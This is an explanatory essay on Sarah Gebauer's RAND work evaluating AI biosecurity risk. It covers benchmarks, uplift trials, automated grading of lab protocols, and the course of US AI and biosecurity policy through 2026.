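# Sarah Gebauer's RAND work in the debate on AI and biosecurity

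## Gebauer's publications at RAND and the terms of the debate

Sarah L. Gebauer is an anesthesiologist, palliative care physician and clinical informaticist who spent about two years at RAND, a US policy research nonprofit, assessing the risks that AI models pose to national security. Her publications from that work concern biosecurity, the effort to keep people from using pathogens or toxins to cause harm. The debate on AI and biosecurity involves two kinds of AI model. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4 or Claude, learns from text, answers questions and writes instructions. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Both are dual-use, meaning that the abilities that help a laboratory develop a vaccine could also help someone start an outbreak. Researchers disagree about how much the models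 would help such a person, and much of the disagreement is about what different tests can measure.

### Career and publications

Gebauer worked as a consultant at Bain before medical school at Stanford. She trained in anesthesia at the University of California, San Francisco, then in palliative care. While on the faculty of the University of New Mexico, she earned a degree in clinical informatics, the study of information systems in medicine. She later joined a small rural practice, and MDCalc's 2026 podcast notes, *Who's Responsible When AI Gets It Wrong?*, still describe her as a practicing rural anesthesiologist.

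Gebauer came to biosecurity through helping to run her hospital's Covid response. She told Joseph, in the podcast *Designing for Health*, that the experience made her think about how much worse it could have been and how to help prevent the next pandemic. RAND was looking at biological risks, and she already had some background in AI. In April 2025 she told Guelich, in *Understanding AI Evaluation and Governance with Dr. Sarah Gebauer* (2025), that she had joined RAND about two years earlier, or around spring 2023. She told Joseph that her job was to work out whether AI could make a known threat more severe or produce one in a new way, and whether either would require new defenses.

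Five publications on AI and biology carry her name, all of them with co-authors:

- An article in *Nature*, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security dates to November 21, 2024. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, urge governments to move faster on testing AI models for pandemic-scale risks, meaning outbreaks that spread between people and harm the public on a very large scale. Gebauer is second of five authors, with Jaspreet Pannu, Greg McKelvey Jr., Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby.
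- *Defining Hazardous Capabilities of Biological AI Models* (RAND, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of experts. She is second of nine authors, again after Pannu, in the reference list of Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*
- *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (RAND, 2025), with Sunishchal Dev as first author. Gebauer comes fifth in a list that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cuts off after ten names.
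- A RAND report of June 12, 2025. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, of LLMs, describe a way to have one LLM mark the laboratory instructions that others write. Gebauer is sixth of seven authors, after Bria Persaud, Jeffrey Lee, Jordan Despanie, Helin Hernandez and Henry Alexander Bradley and before McKelvey.
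- *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (RAND, February 2026), on whether LLMs can design DNA and operate the machine that makes it. Kyle Brady is first author and Gebauer eleventh of fourteen.

Gebauer's record is small, with five publications and none as first author. The order of names is only a rough guide to who did what, so no single finding can fairly be attributed to her individually. McKelvey and Bradley each share at least four of the five with her, which suggests a fairly stable team. RAND as a whole has published a good deal more. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post, ends with a reading list of eight publications from that year, which includes one she co-wrote and omits two others.

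She also did not write the January 2024 RAND study by Mouton and colleagues, which is the one people most likely have in mind when they mention RAND and AI-assisted bioweapons. It was a red-team study, in which experts play attackers to find out what a system would let them do.

### What Gebauer asks of a test

In interviews, Gebauer talks much more about hospitals than about weapons, and Guelich notes that her views are her own, not RAND's. But she told him that the methods for evaluating national-security risks apply widely, including to healthcare, and some of her requirements for clinical tools are directly relevant to biosecurity.

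She wants a comparison with current practice. A doctor will accept an imperfect tool if what it replaces is worse, so an error rate alone is not enough to judge it by. The same comparison applies to an attacker, who already has the internet, textbooks and perhaps a trained friend. An LLM adds to the danger only if it gets the attacker further than those would. Researchers in the field call this uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone.

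She also complained to Guelich that vendors of clinical AI often write their own benchmarks, which makes products hard to compare, and she favored shared public ones. She told Joseph that testers must first know what they are testing and what a good answer looks like, and must have people who know enough to recognize one.

Gebauer's most useful remark for this subject, made to Joseph, is that nobody has really asked where a new virologist is most likely to fail. New PhDs go into the laboratory and take however long they take. Medicine, by contrast, has spent years studying how things go wrong, down to the typical mistakes of new interns, so an evaluator of a clinical tool knows where to look for trouble. If she is right, the missing data is a real handicap for anyone judging a model's laboratory advice. Advice matters most on the steps where beginners get stuck, and without records of those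 steps, experts have to rely on their own judgment, formed long after they stopped being beginners.

### The two worries

The Oxford researcher Sandbrink (2023) was early to distinguish clearly between the risks of the two sorts of model. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, he argued that LLMs would mainly lower the barriers to misuse, while biological AI models, which he calls biological design tools, would mainly raise the ceiling of harm.

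The argument about barriers starts from the fact that few people can do this kind of work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce biological weapons even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, and Sandbrink thinks gaps in knowledge were part of the reason. Unlike a search engine, which returns documents, an LLM can combine many sources, explain the result at a beginner's level and point out things the beginner did not know to ask about. It could also help with planning and with troubleshooting experiments, and in the longer term it might direct laboratory robots.

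The counterargument rests on tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people do not write down. Sandbrink divides it into three kinds, which helps in interpreting the test results. Some is physical, like the muscle memory of using a pipette, and a chatbot may hardly help with that. Some consists of small adjustments that could be put into words but that nobody bothered to publish, and an LLM might help a lot with those. Some is spread across specialties, so no one person has all of it. It is still unclear how large each share is, and the case for worrying about LLMs depends heavily on the answer.

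The argument about the ceiling concerns a different and much smaller group, people who already have the skill, perhaps in a state program. They might use a biological AI model to design something worse than nature produces, or something that existing controls would not recognize. Sandbrink thought terrorists were unlikely to attack with a designed pathogen, since few people want such a thing and designing one would still take skill, time and money. He described the risks in general as still largely speculative.

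Sandbrink also expected the two to converge, with LLMs making biological AI models usable by people who could not otherwise run them. Lee and colleagues at RAND have since tested the early steps of this. They asked seven LLM agents (LLMs that can browse the web, run programs and carry out a task over many steps) which biological tool suits which job, then had them operate two such tools. Many scored at or near 80% when the question simply described a function, but all did worse when they had to work out the right tool from a realistic scenario. The agents could run both tools, though most failed on some attempts, often because they mishandled data or made other mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. So LLMs have lowered the barrier, as Sandbrink expected, at least for the early steps. Lee and colleagues did not test whether an agent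 could take a harmful design through to the end.

Gebauer's publications cover both types of model. The expert meeting was about biological AI models, while the benchmarking report, the automated grader and the DNA study all tested LLMs.

### Four kinds of test

Developers act on the results of such tests. Several have committed to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold is called ASL-3 and OpenAI's is called "High". According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all current thresholds depend on uplift. Most tests do not measure uplift, though, because that requires studies with human participants, which are slow and expensive.

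A harmless example makes it easier to see what each kind of test can show. Suppose the question is whether an LLM lets people who have never baked make a decent loaf of sourdough.

The cheapest approach is a knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score and compare models. One question might ask which gas makes dough rise. A model that correctly picks carbon dioxide may still be unable to write a usable recipe, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a beginner could bake with the model's help. A bad score is more informative than a good one, because a model that cannot answer basic questions is unlikely to teach well.

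That use is fading in biology because scores are now so high. Justen (2025) ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight biology benchmarks. The best outscored the reported expert baselines on several of them, and three of the other tests showed signs of saturation, where scores bunch so close to the top that they no longer separate better models from worse. In a post on *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen cautioned that most benchmarks "still measure what models know, not what they can do". In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks no longer give evaluators any information. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks,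 which in theory bear most on real risk. That makes the remaining hard questions worth watching, though this conclusion depends heavily on the theory.

A graded protocol comes closer to testing whether someone could bake the loaf. The evaluator asks the model for the whole recipe and marks it against a rubric, a list of points an answer must contain to earn marks, such as feeding the starter, letting the dough rest and heating the oven properly. A baker can do the marking, or an autograder, an LLM that scores other models' answers, can do it to save time and money. Persaud and colleagues built an autograder for common laboratory techniques. A high mark shows that the model can produce instructions that include the required steps, but not that a beginner could follow them or would know what to do if the dough turned out too wet.

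*Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* went somewhat further, because the agents had to do part of the job as well as describe it. They designed DNA and operated a simulated version of the machine that makes it. In one case, according to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), the researchers made DNA that an agent had designed for a harmless fluorescent protein and put it into bacteria, and the colonies glowed green. This is good evidence that the design was sound. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes, but the people at the bench could spot what needed changing, and a novice might not have.

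Planning studies, which include most red-team studies, use human participants. For example, one group of would-be bakers gets the internet and another gets the internet and an LLM. Each writes a plan for supplying a café with bread by Saturday, and professional bakers score the plans without knowing which group wrote which. The difference in scores measures uplift, but only in planning. The group without the LLM is essential. Sandbrink pointed out that an early classroom exercise, in which students got worrying information out of chatbots in an hour, had no second group to show what they would have found online anyway. RAND's 2024 study did have a comparison group, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) records that the study's 45 participants showed no statistically significant uplift. Even a large difference would not show whether anyone could bake the bread, because judges may praise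 a plan that fails at the first step requiring manual skill or mark down a clumsy plan that would have worked.

The strongest evidence comes from a laboratory trial with human participants. Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to an LLM group or an internet-only group and gave them a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for work with a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the LLM group completed the whole series, against 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The striking gap between this result and the benchmark scores of the same year is the best reason not to read a high benchmark score as a measure of danger.

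A trial like this has its own limits. If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages come to roughly four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit or harm. The participants were novices, so the result has little bearing on what a trained biologist could do with the same models. A real attacker might also keep trying for much longer than a summer, but would have to work in secret and find their own materials. The trial used models from mid-2025, and better ones have since been released.

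## The call for government testing and the course of US policy

When Gebauer and her four co-authors published their *Nature* article in November 2024, the US government had spent about a year building a system to oversee advanced AI. Two months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that the system was based on. Some of the work continued under new names, but much of the later federal work on biosecurity has dealt with DNA orders and laboratory research.

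### The argument in *Nature*

Pannu and colleagues open with a test at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. Since July 2024, researchers there had been working with OpenAI to see how well its model GPT-4o could help people with routine biology. Participants asked the model questions while they tried to keep cells growing, separate a sample in a centrifuge or introduce foreign genetic material into an organism. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the study as the first of its kind. Erick LeBrun, a research scientist there, said that measuring the dangers of advanced AI in this area remained "largely unexplored".

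The article's argument can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI-assisted biological research could improve human health and well-being.
2. The technology is still unpredictable, and its risks may be significant.
3. Few tests of those risks exist. The Los Alamos study is one of a handful of efforts since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.
4. Governments and scientists have decades of experience in reducing pandemic-scale risks in biological research.
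5. Governments should therefore move faster to say which risks deserve most attention and what adequate testing and mitigation would involve, and they should draw on that experience when they do.

Companies already test their own models, but the article criticizes those tests, which is part of the reason for governments to do the work. Lorenc-Kukuła (2025) summarizes the criticism in *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences*. Anthropic and OpenAI use automated tests, red-teaming and controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI. But the companies often look narrowly at whether a model could help someone develop a bioweapon, and they concentrate on basic laboratory tasks. Most also test one model at a time, although the US government had already pointed to the risk from AI systems working in combination. This last gap seems the most serious,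 because Sandbrink expected LLMs and biological AI models to converge.

The Los Alamos study illustrates the problem. Thousands of laboratories carry out these tasks every day for good purposes, and an attacker would need many of the same skills. If GPT-4o did well, that would show it was a useful laboratory assistant, but not that it made a pandemic more likely. OpenAI was also a partner in testing its own product. That is a sensible way to get access to a model, but it leaves open who decides what result would be alarming.

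The article's concluding call to "move faster" is hard to check. A government could publish a draft guideline and claim to have complied.

### What the Johns Hopkins authors proposed without Gebauer

Gebauer and McKelvey wrote the article as RAND researchers, and their three co-authors were members of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Johns Hopkins group has made more specific proposals in papers that Gebauer did not co-write, and readers could easily credit her with them by mistake.

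The main article is *AI and Biosecurity*, published in *Science* in August 2024 with Doni Bloomfield as first author. It proposes that national governments, including the US government, pass legislation and set mandatory rules to keep advanced biological AI models from contributing substantially to large-scale harm. By then, TIME reported, 175 people had signed voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in biological design. Anita Cicero, who signed them and co-authored both articles, thought the commitments important but insufficient. She and her co-authors pointed out that society does not rely on voluntary promises in other high-risk work, such as research with live Ebola virus. They wanted governments to work with specialists in machine learning, infectious disease and ethics on a "battery of tests" that a biological AI model would have to undergo before release.

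A second paper, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, came out in May 2025 with Pannu as first author. It starts from the view that almost all biological research can be done at minimal risk to society and that the serious danger lies in a few limited areas. On its *AIxBio* page, the Center for Health Security names two harms that governance should cover at a minimum. AI could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or to create new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic or an equivalent outbreak in animals or plants. The Johns Hopkins group has thus given its own answer to the question, put to governments in the *Nature* article, of which risks matter most.

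### The objection that policy was ahead of the evidence

A few weeks after the *Nature* article, Aidan Peppin of Cohere For AI and twelve co-authors published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Four of the thirteen worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in light regulation, but most came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

Peppin and his co-authors started from the premise that anyone who says AI raises biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account. They concluded that the field had neither. Of the four studies of LLM-assisted planning that they reviewed, three involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and none gave clear evidence of uplift beyond what the internet already provides. More fundamentally, getting information is only an early step. An attacker must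 also obtain materials and equipment, make the agent and release it, and they knew of no empirical study that connected access to an LLM with success at those later stages.

The paper recommends that researchers study the whole chain and give more attention to models built for biology than to general-purpose models. It says policymakers should work on better accounts of the threat and better experiments, and should not rely on or mandate tests that lack rigor. It still treats biological harm from AI as a future risk and warns that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

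Pannu and colleagues could answer much of this criticism from their own text. They call the technology unpredictable and its risks potentially significant, and they ask governments to find out which risks are real priorities. Their argument already assumes that the evidence is thin, so pointing this out does not refute it. They also share a complaint with Peppin and his co-authors, who found that AI safety papers and the established literature on managing biological risk rarely cite each other. In the *Nature* article, Pannu and colleagues ask governments to draw on that older experience.

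The central disagreement is over what to do while the evidence is poor. Someone who fears a pandemic will want rules early, because a disaster could happen before there is proof. Someone who distrusts the tests will worry that requiring a bad one would waste money and might reassure people about a dangerous model. This objection applies most strongly to the *Science* article, which proposes mandatory rules, and much less to a request for more and better testing, which is close to what Peppin and his co-authors recommend.

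### The executive order and the AI Safety Institute

By the time of this exchange, the US government already had a rule that singled out biology. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 used computing power as a rough proxy for danger. Developers had to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers had to share information including safety test results, but they did not need a license under the order to release a model.

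Peppin and his co-authors had doubts about such thresholds and thought them impractical for biological AI models, because these need far less computing than the largest LLMs. More computing does not always produce a more capable model, and some small models match or beat larger ones. A developer could also manipulate the share of biological data in the training set so that a model no longer counted as biological. These are good reasons not to treat 10²³ as the point where danger begins. They matter less for a reporting rule than for a ban, because a false alarm would only mean some paperwork for the developer. The loophole in the definition would be a problem in either case.

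The order also asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI could increase biosecurity risks and how to reduce them, as quoted in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*. Their report came out in 2025, when the order was no longer in force. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026) write in *From capability uplift to capability governance* that the report proposes an "if–then" approach, in which observers watch for agreed signs that a worrying capability is emerging. Participants at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* favored the same approach, partly because it lets governments act in time even when no one can fully quantify the risk.

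Testing was mainly the job of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department set up after the order. In August 2024, AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. It also issued draft guidance in 2024 on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, followed by a second draft in early 2025, and asked the public for comments on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting test results proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites AISI in support of replacing multiple-choice questions with tasks closer to real misuse.

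AISI was therefore already working on the *Nature* article's question about adequate testing in November 2024. The Center for Health Security, the institution of the article's Johns Hopkins authors, submitted its response on chemical and biological models on December 3, twelve days after the article appeared, and commented on both drafts of the guidance. The Center thus had a direct channel to the officials concerned. Its responses show that it participated, but not that it had influence, and they were submitted by the Center, not by Gebauer.

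### Revocation, CAISI and the Action Plan

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the legal basis for the reporting threshold for biological models. AISI remained in place, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety." The department presented the change as a move away from regulation, but kept biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons on a short list of "demonstrable risks" for CAISI to evaluate. The word "demonstrable" suggests that the administration's view of the evidence was closer to Peppin's than to Bloomfield's, although testing for biological risk continued under both names.

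The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It recommended that CAISI evaluate the most advanced models for national-security risks, working with their developers and other agencies. On biology, it recommended that institutions with federal research funding order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. Such a plan directs agencies but does not by itself bind AI developers.

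Of the article's requests, the one for government testing fared best. The US government continued to evaluate models, but developers cooperated voluntarily and no longer had to report as the 2023 order had required. Voluntary testing can work with a few large companies that want good relations with Washington. It is less suited to biological AI models, because many of them come from universities and small groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of those that the count's compilers classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone could download and alter them. After releasing a model this way, a developer can no longer monitor its users or withdraw access, and any later government test can only assess a model that is already in circulation.

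### The position in late 2026

The request to say which risks matter most has been only partly answered. The National Academies and the Johns Hopkins group have proposed ways to set priorities, but in September 2026 Chan and colleagues found that developers and policymakers still had no clear, consistently applied boundaries for the most dangerous capabilities. They also reported interviews with 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy, 74% of whom wanted clearer governance standards.

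The government was also rewriting its oversight of risky biology, which complicated the appeal to decades of experience. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding certain gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities) abroad, and to suspend other dangerous federally funded work of that kind until a new framework was ready. The policy that followed in July 2026 prohibits federal support for defined categories of such research and sets up risk-based review for other work in the life sciences. As Chan and colleagues describe them, these rules apply to research and its funding. They do not establish a review of AI models on the same principles, which is closer to what the *Nature* article called for.

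Mitigation has progressed most clearly in DNA screening, but coverage is still incomplete. A new federal policy covers recipients of federal grants, according to *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, a page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Extending the policy to everyone else would take an act of Congress. Chan and colleagues found no binding system for verifying either DNA synthesis or access to models.

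Calls for action have grown outside government. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes current US measures as "ill-equipped" for AI-enabled threats and recommends several layers of defense. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* made AI its sixteenth technology priority and called for national investment in model evaluation and safeguards, much as the *Nature* article had twenty months earlier.

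RAND's own position has become broader. In August 2026 a RAND team led by Steph Guerra published nine measures against a large-scale biological attack that uses AI. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, groups their purposes under four headings:

- managing access to information that could help an attacker
- disrupting access to the materials needed for a weapon
- detecting signs of misuse early
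- deterring people from trying, partly through a public health system good enough to make an attack less worthwhile

Guerra told Owens that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The team was more worried about open biological tools and data than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access to much of what they own. Guerra proposes tiered access, under which legitimate scientists could still use the datasets most open to misuse. But open data has helped biology advance, and any permission system will slow some honest researchers down.

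The nine measures cover far more of the steps from idea to attack than model testing does, which partly answers Peppin's complaint about studying models in isolation. They also make the 2024 article look dated in one respect, because if a dangerous model may already be publicly available, a government needs defenses that still work after a test has failed or come too late. Testing is still useful for deciding how urgently to build those defenses.

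### Who has cited the two publications

The *Nature* article and the June 2025 report on automated grading have both been cited, mostly for background or method. Lorenc-Kukuła's general survey of AI tools in the life sciences relies on the *Nature* article for facts about the 2023 order and the new safety institutes, and for its criticism of company tests, but does not take up its call to governments. The survey, published on March 31, 2025, describes the reporting rule in the present tense, more than two months after its revocation. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite a 2024 paper by Pannu as background on Covid-19. That could be the *Nature* article or a preprint that Pannu and the Johns Hopkins group posted in June 2024.

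The grading report has had a more practical use in a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society on what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. They cite the report several times on grading method, for instance on how the choice and setup of the grading model affect its accuracy, and on how the report's marking rules were corrected after proving too rigid. They also ask developers to state in their published reports which results, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which bears on the *Nature* article's question about adequate testing. But the standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still have run a weak test.

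Chan and colleagues cite neither publication in their review of the field, but they do cite the RAND benchmarking report that Gebauer co-wrote, for the point that tests should report uplift separately for people with different levels of expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the Johns Hopkins group's *Science* article and its June 2024 preprint, neither of which is Gebauer's work. None of the works that cite the two publications is a US government document, so there is no basis for crediting either with a change in federal policy.

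## The automated grader for laboratory protocols

Any government that took up the *Nature* article's call for testing would need experts to mark the models' laboratory instructions, which is expensive and has to be repeated for every new model. Three biologists each marking 48 answers from each of 11 models would make 1,584 separate judgments. In a June 2025 RAND report, Gebauer and her co-authors tried to hand most of that work to an LLM.

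### Method and results

Persaud and colleagues tested models by asking them knowledge questions about biology and by asking them for protocols, the step-by-step instructions a person follows at the bench. The protocols covered common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make a proxy, or stand-in, for a biological threat. Using a proxy lets evaluators study the relevant skills without asking a model for a weapon, but any conclusion about weapons then depends on how closely the proxy resembles a real threat.

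Biologists write a rubric for each question. A model answers the question, and the autograder marks the answer against the rubric. To check these marks, the researchers compared them with the marks that human experts gave using the same rubrics.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes the expert-graded set, called BioTAQ. It has 48 questions, each with one answer from a model and a rubric of 1 to 22 items. Three biologists with doctorates graded the answers.

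The autograder marked 11 models and gave its highest scores to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a year later, so both were old when the report came out, and the ranking is now only of historical interest. Scores also rose with a model's general reasoning ability, and this finding is still relevant. It suggests that laboratory instructions will improve as models improve, even if no developer trains for them. It also raises doubt about how much the test adds, since an evaluator could learn much the same from a cheaper test of reasoning. A reasoning test would miss a model that is unusually good at biology for its general ability, but 11 models are too few to show how often that happens.

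The authors found that an LLM can provide "relevant instructions" for common laboratory procedures, which is a more modest claim than saying that the instructions work.

### A worked rubric

A classroom exercise shows how a score arises. Suppose the task is to extract DNA from strawberries, and the evaluator has written this (invented) rubric:

| Item | Marks |
|---|---|
| Mash the strawberries | 1 |
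| Add detergent to break open the cells | 2 |
| Add salt to help the DNA clump | 1 |
| Strain the mixture, keep the liquid and throw away the pulp | 2 |
| Add cold alcohol to bring the DNA out as white strands | 3 |
| Lift out the strands with a stick | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** |

One model's answer leaves out the salt but gets everything else right and in order. It scores 9, and a student who followed it would probably still see some DNA. Another model's answer is fluent and explains all six items, but it tells the student to add the alcohol before straining. The DNA clumps while it is still mixed with the pulp, and the student throws most of it away. This answer scores 10 because it includes every item and the rubric does not mention order.

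Persaud and colleagues say they still had to address two problems in rubric design, clarity and the sequence of steps. The evaluator here could fix the sequence problem by changing the fifth item to "after straining, add cold alcohol to the liquid". But someone has to foresee each such mistake, and a stricter rule may also fail a sound answer that uses a different method.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, dealt with part of this by giving every answer two scores, which Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe in *Long-Form Tasks*. The partial-credit score adds up points much as the strawberry rubric does. The end-to-end score runs from 0 to 10. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the autograder stops at the first level the answer fails. Any answer below 5 lacks something essential. If the evaluator made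 straining before adding the alcohol a requirement for level 5, the fluent strawberry answer could score no higher than 4, however good the rest was. The partial-credit score is still useful because it separates an answer with one fatal gap from one with many.

### How well the grader agrees with experts

Persaud and colleagues report that their autograder reached parity with human experts, but they call the evidence preliminary and say that only a more rigorous study could settle how accurate it is. Their caution is justified because the experts and the autograder used the same rubrics. Parity therefore means that an LLM can apply a rubric about as well as a biologist can, and both could give 10 out of 10 to strawberry instructions that fail.

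According to Dev and colleagues, all 48 answers in the expert-graded set came from Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. A weak model's mistakes are often easy to spot because it leaves things out, while a strong model is more likely to make a subtle mistake in an answer that looks complete. If the finding of parity is based on Mistral's answers, it is weakest for the strong models that evaluators worry about most.

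The British team's results suggest that this is a real problem. They asked models from late 2024 for instructions to genetically modify a petunia, and the autograder judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview to be feasible. When human experts checked a small sample of the answers that the autograder had passed, they downgraded more than 70% of them, usually because it had accepted a generic description where the rubric required the name of a particular component. The autograder therefore did poorly on the answers that would cause alarm, but 70% is not its overall error rate, because the experts saw only answers that had passed and so could not find marks that were too low.

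Pencharz and colleagues also found that the autograder sometimes gave credit for information that was not in the answer, and that it could not check facts. It could mark a valid method too low if the rubric did not include it. Its marks correlated strongly with experts' marks, but only after several rounds of work on the rubric and the grading prompt, and little of that work carried over to the next task. The autograder therefore saves less expert time than it first appears to, because experts still have to write and revise rubrics.

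The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues is a useful test for claims of this kind. At a minimum, a developer should state whether anyone checked the autograder against human experts or another autograder. If experts did the checking, the developer should give their number and qualifications. Full credit requires a statistic for the level of agreement, so the word "parity" alone would not be enough.

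Dev and colleagues supplied such a statistic in April 2026. Their study also came from RAND, but it is a fairly independent check because none of them had worked on the 2025 report. Gebauer is not an author of the study or of the RAND reports on biological tools and on benchmarks that followed that summer.

Dev and colleagues compared five ways of instructing an autograder. The simplest uses one prompt containing the whole rubric to get a mark. Another marks each item separately and adds up the results. The other three have an LLM rewrite the rubric in more detail, break it into weighted subcriteria, or use software to tune the wording of the prompt. They recommend the simplest method as the default because it was the most accurate overall and the more elaborate methods often made the marking worse.

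Their headline figure is that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure comes from two other test sets, one on agents ordering DNA and one on harmful requests, where they compared it with weaker or older grading models. On BioTAQ, the contest between the single rubric and item-by-item marking was much closer. The table gives the average distance from the experts' mark, as a share of the marking scale:

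| Grading model | Single rubric | Item by item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

The larger models did slightly better with the whole rubric and the smaller ones did better with one item at a time, though most of these differences could be due to chance. Even the lowest average error, 12%, would be 1.2 marks on the strawberry question. That is accurate enough to tell a good answer from a bad one, but not to tell a 9 from a 10.

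Dev and colleagues also had three research assistants, with no more than introductory college biology, mark the same 48 answers. GPT-4.1's average error was 1.5 percentage points lower than theirs, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the researchers estimate that it used less than a thousandth as much time and money. This suggests that marking requires little knowledge of biology once a good rubric exists. Most of the expertise is in the rubric, and an autograder will not make up for what the rubric leaves out.

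The study strengthens the 2025 report's case that automated grading is feasible and cheap. It does not resolve the doubt about strong models, since the BioTAQ answers still came from Mistral-7B. Dev and colleagues themselves urge developers to check an autograder against experts before using it. RAND has withheld the BioTAQ questions because of their dual-use content, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the check.

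*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) uses the same general method. It has 149 tasks, drawn from 96 published protocols, in which a model must extend or modify a protocol. An LLM grades the answers one criterion at a time, though Dev and colleagues found no consistent advantage in grading this way. Two grading models gave similar scores in trials, which suggests the grading is consistent, but two LLMs can make the same mistake.

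### From a high score to danger

A high score is weak evidence of danger. Even if the grader were perfect and the rubric caught every mistake, a high score would mean only that the instructions would probably work for someone who followed them exactly. For common techniques, an attacker can already find good instructions in textbooks and published protocols, and the grader does not compare a model's answer with those. The attacker would also have to combine many techniques into one project and carry them out. A high score is still a good reason to run a more expensive test, such as a trial with human participants.

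The quality of written advice seems to matter, which is an argument for grading it and for using rubrics that test whether it is correct. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the records of the 2025 laboratory trial and found that wrong advice from the models, as well as inexperience, had held novices back. The usual objection to such grading is that written instructions are not laboratory skill, and Pencharz and colleagues accept much of it. Their tasks leave out the trial and error of real experiments, and they say it is unclear whether the scores indicate how much a model would help in a laboratory.

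A grader also needs questions that models can still get wrong. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, including some that their designers had built to capture practical laboratory skills. The statistical method that Ellison and colleagues used to find the questions that still separate one model from another is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In a common version of the theory, the chance of a correct answer is

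1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1 and two models whose abilities differ by one unit. On a question three units below the weaker model's ability, their chances are 95% and 98%, and an evaluator would need a great many such questions to tell them apart. On a question halfway between their abilities, the chances are 38% and 62%.

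Uninformative questions are a bigger problem for the 2025 grader than inaccurate marking, because it tests common techniques, which are probably among the first that models master. If every new model scored near the top, a more accurate grader would not help tell them apart. The approach will remain useful only with harder tasks, which need new rubrics from experts.

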